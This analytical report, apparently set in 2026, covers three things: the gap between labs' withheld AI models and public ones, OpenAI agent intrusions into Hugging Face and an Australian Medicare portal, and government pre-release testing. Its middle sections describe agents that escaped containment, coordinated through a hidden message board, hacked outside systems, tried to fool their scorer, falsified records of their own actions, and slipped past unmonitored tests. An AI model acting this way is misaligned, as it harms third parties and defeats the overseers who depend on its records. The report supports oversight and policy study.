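| Claude version used for the Riemann proof | 16 November | 20 November | Not by 24 November | At least 8 days |

The last row shows that these minimums may be far below the true gap. Claude's timeline of the work on the Riemann hypothesis begins on 6 October. If Alpöge used the same model from the start, the lab had it for at least 49 days before Mills described it as unreleased on 24 November. If it was also the model from the August post, the lab had it for at least 106 days. The published evidence is consistent with both figures and with the minimum in the table.

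Measuring the gap in days also requires someone to judge when a released model has caught up, and that judgement may be wrong for the ability that matters most. The number of days doesn't measure how much research happened in that time, as the progress multiplier in the scenario shows.

### Converting scores into months

Another approach is to compare test scores and ask how long progress normally takes to cover the difference. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The method gives every benchmark a difficulty and every model an ability, choosing the values that best explain the results. The best public score has recently risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Suppose that an unreleased model scores 5 points above the best model on sale. The public is then behind by

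5 ÷ 16 × 12 = 3.75 months

at the faster rate, and by

5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3 months

at the slower one. Errors in the scores matter more than this difference between the rates. If the true gap could be anything from 2 to 8 points, the lag could be anything from 1.5 to 6.9 months.

Anthropic tried something similar for Mythos Preview, using its own version of the index. It drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. The model scored above the company's previous trend, but the error bars were large because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast recently as before, depending on where the company split the trend. The acceleration looks real, but the range is too wide to be much use for estimating a lag in months.

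The length of the gap in months also depends on whether it is measured at the lab's pace or the public's. If a lab's models improve twice as fast as public ones, the lab gains those 5 points in two months, while public models take about four. An average over hundreds of tests can also hide a dangerous skill. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, which a reader could not have learned from the overall score alone.

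### Results as evidence of a hidden model

A startling result can reveal a capability that no benchmark score would have shown. Outsiders were able to verify the Riemann proof in a day using Lean, without access to the model that found it. But we can infer a gap between withheld and public models from such a result only if we know that the models on sale could not have produced it, and in 2026 they produced some comparable work.

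In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem. Several independent mathematicians have verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He and Buckmaster also worked on fluids for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to the weblog of Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. These expert mathematicians were using tools that customers could buy, and they seem to have come close to what OpenAI's secret model did a few weeks later.

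Money is another explanation. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars running 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. A university department with the same model but a smaller budget would not have had the same result, and a lab with an older model and OpenAI's budget might have made some of the same progress. Separating the effect of the model from that of the money would require giving the public and unreleased models the same problem, budget and human help, which only the labs can do.

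The labs also hold most of the other numbers needed here, including the dates when each training run finished and when staff began using the model, the scores of unreleased models on tests also run on released ones, and the number of attempts that failed before one succeeded. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published some figures on training, but outsiders could not fill in the second table from public documents.

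### Dangerous, unfinished or too useful to share

A lab may withhold a model because customers could do harm with it, because it doesn't work properly yet, or because the lab gains more by keeping it to itself. The reason matters because only the last one gives the lab a reason to withhold the model indefinitely.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a model withheld because customers could misuse it. Anthropic had seen it break into real software. By contrast, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it did not know what the model might do in the world, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

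But Anthropic gained from the model in the meantime. According to a passage of the system card reproduced in the post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less human supervision than it had given earlier models. It did this because the model was unusually reliable, although in rare cases the model took reckless actions, which some early versions seemingly hid. A model can therefore be a real danger to the public and a real advantage to the lab at the same time.

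GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like an unfinished product. OpenAI planned to find out why the model's behaviour got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was selling a successor. The model's tendency to exceed its permissions was also dangerous, but in a different way from Mythos Preview's hacking skill. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but a model that exceeds its permissions is at least as much of a problem for the lab's employees, whose versions may have broader permissions.

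Neither lab has clearly explained why it is withholding its mathematics models. Anthropic's label, "research version", suggests an unfinished model, and such models may also be too expensive to serve to millions of people. Commercial advantage would explain the decision equally well. Knowing how a lab uses a model internally would help distinguish these explanations. A lab would probably keep an unreliable model away from its own important systems, but use a model it was saving for itself on as much research as its chips allowed.

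### Evidence that the gap is small

Labs released models throughout 2026, and the lead changed hands quickly. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points on 7 September. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A lab withholding a far better model could presumably have stayed in first place easily by releasing it.

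Models whose weights anyone can download are also usually only a few months behind the best closed ones. In September, Xiaomi claimed that one of its downloadable models scored 46 on the same index. Outsiders can study such models without any lab's permission and learn roughly what the labs were selling a few months earlier.

This is decent evidence against a hidden lead of years, but weaker evidence against a lead of months, because it only covers released models. If downloadable models trail the best products by four months, and those products trail the labs' internal models by three and a half, a researcher who relies on downloadable models is seven and a half months behind the labs. The lead would also change hands quickly if several labs each held back a better model and released something whenever a rival overtook them. In the scenario, OpenBrain does this with Agent-3-mini.

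The Mythos case is more direct evidence against a lasting gap. Anthropic had strong reasons to withhold that model, yet a model of its class was on general sale fifteen weeks after staff first used Mythos. By November, however, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public, according to Mills. If the labs do stop, the fifteen-week lag in the spring will be a poor guide to the next one.

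### How much of the AI 2027 premise holds

The scenario's premise about access had come true by late 2026, somewhat earlier than predicted. Two leading labs had models that outsiders could not use, and at least one had used such a model widely in its own work. The public was weeks or months behind, compared with six months in the scenario, from January to July 2027.

The scenario's prediction of secrecy mostly did not hold. In the scenario, OpenBrain's customers learn nothing of Agent-2 when it appears. Anthropic, by contrast, published a system card of more than 200 pages for a model it wasn't selling, and OpenAI told a newspaper why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Outside evaluators had access to Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's own staff, although access varied between governments, and Britain had no access to the later Mythos 5.1. The evidence is biased towards openness, however,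 because a model that a lab kept entirely secret would not appear in either table.

The largest difference is in the pace of research. Anthropic calculated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported with Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, by its calculation. The major discoveries that some employees at first credited to the model turned out to be smaller than they had thought, or to be competent execution of a person's plan. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer.

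If AI less than doubled the pace of progress, as Anthropic estimated, the three and a half months between first internal use and the release of Fable 5 put the public less than seven months of ordinary progress behind. In the scenario's June 2027, a six-month lag puts the public about 30 months behind by the same measure. Anthropic made its estimate in April, before the mathematics results, and wrote that it was less confident of its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It based that conclusion partly on interviews with the researchers behind the recent gains, who said that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public because the details of the research are commercially sensitive.

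## The intrusions of summer 2026: when the victims, governments and public were told

In July 2026, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part. OpenAI was testing both models' hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents taking the test (copies of the models that use software tools and work for long periods without a person directing them) escaped the environment meant to contain them. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Both cases left detailed records of who found out, when and how.

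### Hugging Face: the warnings and the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the message board and to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes both episodes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to them.

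On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software to the tests. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, took the service offline and fixed the flaw it had found. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the service, and on 7 July it restarted the hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, although colleagues had come across it twice.

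The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The company detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model the system used or who had launched it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

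On 19 July, shortly after noon UTC, another alert at OpenAI showed that the agents had attacked the company's own internal systems. At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them in its response to the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) wrote that his favourite detail was that OpenAI learned it was the attacker while trying to warn the victim.

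On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The public did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

Ten days is fast for this kind of discovery, partly because of luck. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July, and that activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, they would not have triggered that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server name, but many victims would have lacked a security team able to do so.

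### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) first described the model mainly responsible as a "pre-release model", which readers could easily take to mean its next product. A week later it corrected this, saying the model was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

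The public learned of the early July security incident on 5 August, when OpenAI employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about how agents had been passing messages for months (Fortune, 2026). The technical report, published on 26 August, described what staff had noticed in May and June. It also gave the first public details of agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, 92 days earlier, during unrelated research. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

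The public therefore learned who was responsible ten days after the attack began, but waited another 36 days for a full account of the missed warnings. For much of that time, OpenAI was still investigating and still finding copies of the model. Staff reported that OpenAI had shut down all workloads using that family of models by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still in light use.

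### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has an online portal with figures on the use and cost of medical services. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into the portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

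Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September.

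The email went to an address where members of the public can report security problems. It described a "security vulnerability", stated that an OpenAI model had used it, and offered the agency a briefing. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. Staff, who checked the inbox once a day, found it about 36 hours later. After the weekend, they began checking whether the flaw was real.

Services Australia reported the breach to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The Prime Minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* also says the news reached the Prime Minister's office that weekend, and that Services Australia was in contact with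 Gallagher the week before.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in its models, along with six incident reports. None of them seems to cover the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", though it says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

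Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, 97 days after it happened. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. The delay is usually given as 84 days, but that figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email notifying the government. Using the same country's dates for both, the delay was 83 days. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

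### Where the time went

The two delays divide into the same steps. The Hugging Face delay runs from 11 July, when the attack began, and the Medicare delay runs from 18 June.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: OpenAI finds the activity | 8 days | 55 days at most |
| Reporting: OpenAI tells the victim | 1 day | 29 days at least |
| Understanding: the news reaches people who can judge it | None, as the victim was already investigating | 9 days |
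| Acting: someone makes a public statement | 1 day, by OpenAI | 4 days, by the Prime Minister, who also ordered a review |
| Total | 10 days | 97 days |

The Medicare total would have been 42 days if OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, 68 if it had told Services Australia on the day it recorded the breach, and 88 if the agency had passed the email straight to the top of government. The largest reduction would therefore have come from faster detection at OpenAI, before anyone there had to decide about disclosure.

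The delay in the Hugging Face case can also be measured from 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet by a route that staff noticed around the same time. OpenAI then took 55 days, until 20 July, to work out how serious the problem was. The people who had seen the early signs were not the people running the response in July. Measured this way, the delay was mainly a failure to understand the problem, caused by an information gap inside the company.

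No outsider had forced OpenAI to stop or change anything by the end of either count, so neither total measures time to oversight. OpenAI shut down its own model, and Hugging Face could only repair its own systems. In the week of OpenAI's technical report, about six weeks after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena obtains information but does not restrict a model. A Senate inquiry followed in September. Australia's taskforce was assigned to review the breach and find gaps in the law, and officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any existing law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Australia's ABC.

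### Secrecy or ignorance

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face delay mainly to not knowing about the break-in. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. These covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack.

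The evidence supports this explanation for the attack itself. OpenAI restarted its tests four days before the attack, which it is unlikely to have done if it had understood what the agents were doing, and it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But a company that can monitor its models and leaves some tests unmonitored is partly responsible for what it fails to notice. OpenAI had the most reason to watch these tests closely, because it had turned off other safeguards to measure how well the models could hack.

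OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 of the 84 days before it sent its email. It may have spent that time checking the facts, consulting lawyers or working out whom to contact, and the published record does not show how much of the delay was due to reluctance. According to Albanese, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, argued that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report met none of these requirements.

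Delaying a public announcement can improve security, because attackers could read about a flaw and use it before it is fixed. This doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner of the affected system, who cannot fix the flaw without knowing about it. It could justify some of the 13 days between the email and Albanese's announcement, when Services Australia was confirming the flaw and strengthening its systems. Politics also seems to have affected the timing. The released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

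Whatever state law required of OpenAI, a rule that labs must tell a victim within three days of discovering a breach would have cut at least 26 of the 97 days, though none of the first 55. A deadline that starts with discovery also gives a lab a mild incentive not to look hard for breaches, unless the law requires monitoring as well.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on call on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have stopped that test if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. It might not have prevented the later attack, which came from tests that OpenAI started on 7 July.

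### Other labs' disclosures

Several other disclosures followed in the weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. The dates are less exact, and what prompted each disclosure matters as much as how long it took.

| Company | Event | Public disclosure | Delay | What prompted the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intrusions from April onwards | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Its own announcement, nine days after OpenAI's |
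| Google | An incident in May | September | 3 to 5 months | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| Meta | An intrusion during testing | August | Unclear | Its own announcement, weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | An internal deployment that it paused and resumed | July | Unclear | Its own account, after use had resumed |

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incorrect setup suggests that Anthropic believed the tests were sealed off and so did not know about the breaches for at least part of the delay. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing before release.

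The timing has two plausible explanations. The Hugging Face attack may have led other labs to search their own records, as OpenAI did before it found the Medicare breach. Or the labs may already have known, and found disclosure easier once a rival had admitted to something worse. If they hadn't known, better monitoring would have shortened the delays, but if they had, only outside pressure would have helped. The Google case fits the second explanation better, since the company confirmed the incident only after journalists reported it.

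OpenAI's paused deployment had no outside victim who could notice a break-in or go to the police. When OpenAI described the episode in July, it had already decided to stop using the model internally and then to resume, so outsiders could read its reasons but could not question them before the restart. The intrusions may therefore give too favourable a picture of how quickly news leaves a lab, because they damaged the systems of outsiders, who could report what had happened. If a dangerous model stayed within the company's network, there would be no outside victims to report it.

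Even when an intrusion has a victim, it can go unnoticed outside the lab. Hugging Face, which uses AI to sort through its security alerts, detected the attack within days. Services Australia apparently did not know that anyone had broken into its portal until it read OpenAI's email. The public also depends on how each lab searches for intrusions and what it considers worth reporting. On 28 July, 40 days after the Medicare breach, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That was probably true, but Australian officials could not have learned about the portal breach from it.

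### What the outside investigators could check

Eight days after admitting to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The team published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

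The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it gave them a larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators tested how complete the larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

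This access let them correct the public account. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also showed how much OpenAI had missed. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board in less than a week, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

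Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues did outline them. OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other method.

According to Redwood Research, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded other questions, including whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good its internal investigation and planned fixes were. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers, or inspect the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators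 stated that, apart from removals they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. Outsiders can confirm some of the dates, such as those of Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's calls to Hugging Face, and Services Australia has the email of 10 September. But the dates on which OpenAI's own staff noticed something come almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. Noticing was the longest step in both cases, and it is the step outsiders are least able to check.

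The evidence had weaknesses too. Agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, all apparently tests. Agents also gained control of the systems that held the message board on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it for the investigators. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted anything but could not rule it out. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view uncritically. They found no sign that it was lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

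Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in, and wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though not their main conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation would trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI covered neither question, so OpenAI was still assessing its own remedies when it began restarting research in August.

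## What governments get to test: Washington's request to keep new models from Britain

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Two government bodies specialise in testing models before release: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can force a lab to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, and at least one did.

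### How pre-release testing works

When a lab plans a release, it lets UK AISI use the model, usually on the lab's own servers so the weights stay with the company. Testers find out how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it acts beyond its instructions. Sometimes they get a version without the safeguards that customers will have. They report their findings to the lab, which decides whether to fix anything or delay the release. UK AISI is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

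All of this is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic first made agreements with the American testers in 2024. The two companies had renegotiated those agreements by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). UK AISI also has voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

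No law sets how long testers get to examine a model. The closest thing to a standard comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised labs to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access before release.

The start of a pre-release testing period depends on the release date, however long the lab has already had the model. The Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview 42 days after Anthropic's staff did, and the public got a similar model 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview. A 30-day testing period before those dates would have started 12 or 75 days after staff got access. The period never starts if a lab never releases the model. For example, OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so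 no release date would have prompted a government test of it.

The institutes may publish some of what they find, usually after a model's release. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their reports appeared about four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two weeks after that of o1. In August 2026 UK AISI announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Published findings leave out details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so officials can know much more than the public about a test.

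### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

In September 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its Mythos model, available only to certain American organisations. UK AISI did not receive it, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, he wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

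This is a fair defence if several labs reach the same level at about the same time, because a tester can then learn about one lab's model from another's. But UK AISI cannot tell whether a model it has never used is much more capable than other labs' models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy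 for every new frontier model.

The companies could legally refuse. But they had to choose between withholding models from one of the best-resourced government testers and risking the White House's displeasure, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which cites Politico. Anthropic appeared to comply.

The official's reason is more convincing for Mythos 5.1 than for other models. A model that finds zero-days may find them in American government systems, and every extra user, even an ally, could leak the findings. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Once those models were on sale, UK AISI could use them like any other customer, so withholding them could protect American systems only before the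 launch, or by denying British testers the versions without safeguards. The claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless Washington had finished its own review of that model first.

Britain learned of the restriction gradually. According to Bloomberg reporting in Business Standard, Anthropic told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, but did not explain why. The British public first got an explanation when an American official spoke to a news outlet.

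### The reversal in October

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.1.

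LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the restored access. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Even a short interruption could deprive the institute of most of its time with a model, since 17 days is more than half of a 30-day testing period.

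### Why AI 2027 got the outcome right and the cause wrong

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Britain lacks access to OpenBrain's best model because the lab promised early access only to models it deploys externally. In September 2026 Britain also lacked access to a leading American model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but the obstacle was the American government. Anthropic had released the model to outside organisations, so a promise like OpenBrain's would have covered it. In *AI 2027*, the American government eventually grants Britain access.

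These two causes need different remedies. If OpenBrain had promised access to any model its staff used, Britain could have tested Agent-3 in the spring of 2027, but the same promise would not have overcome the White House's request in 2026. October's reversal restores access to models "before they are released", in the British government's words, so a lab could honour it fully and still withhold a model it kept for its own use.

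Britain also regained access much faster than in the scenario, where it waits five months after Agent-3 first appears and then gets only limited use. This is some evidence that an ally without a frontier lab can bargain, although Britain had a well-regarded testing institute to offer, which most countries lack.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Washington once had a right to information about AI models whether or not companies released them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies training very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. The duty applied provisionally to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on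 biological sequences.

Suppose a lab trains a model on 20,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they do 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so the run reaches the threshold after

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>19</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about 116 days. Officials would have heard of the plan before the run began, months before anyone could use the model.

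The threshold measured the size of a training run, not what the model could do. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, and a lab could train it without reporting anything. The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold, but someone there would have had to keep up with the research. The reporting duty also gave officials information but no power to stop a run.

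Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. The reporting duty ended more than a year before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Had it still applied, the company would probably have had to report that model's training and test results even if it never sold the model.

### Requests and orders in the summer of 2026

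Mythos Preview pushed the administration back towards oversight. By the time the White House was discussing a review of new models in the spring, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*, although the public could not.

The order of 2 June set up a voluntary system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA administers classified benchmarks, which labs may use to measure their models' hacking ability. If a model scores above a certain level, the lab can give the government early access to it. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Because the benchmarks measure hacking,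 a model could be excellent at AI research, or deceive its users, without crossing the level that prompts early access.

The administration acted before this system was ready. In June it placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then pulled both Mythos and Fable, Gold reports for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Bloomberg described the order as a ban on releasing the models to any foreign national. Anthropic presumably withdrew them altogether because it could not check every customer's nationality.

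The administration also asked Meta to share its models for review, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the American government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

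That week, OpenAI executives told journalists that the voluntary framework in the June order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The deadline for designing it was 1 August. On 4 August, officials met company leaders to finalise a review process only for closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It was unclear whether the White House would publish the details or how it would enforce them.

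The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners who get early access through their restricted-release programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources dispute. Washington had gained a great deal of influence over who outside a lab could use a model, but no comparable say over what the lab did with it internally.

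### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They promised stronger internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

At a meeting on 3 December the administration and the companies set dates for parts of it. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should have announced how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord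 on Thursday* (2026).

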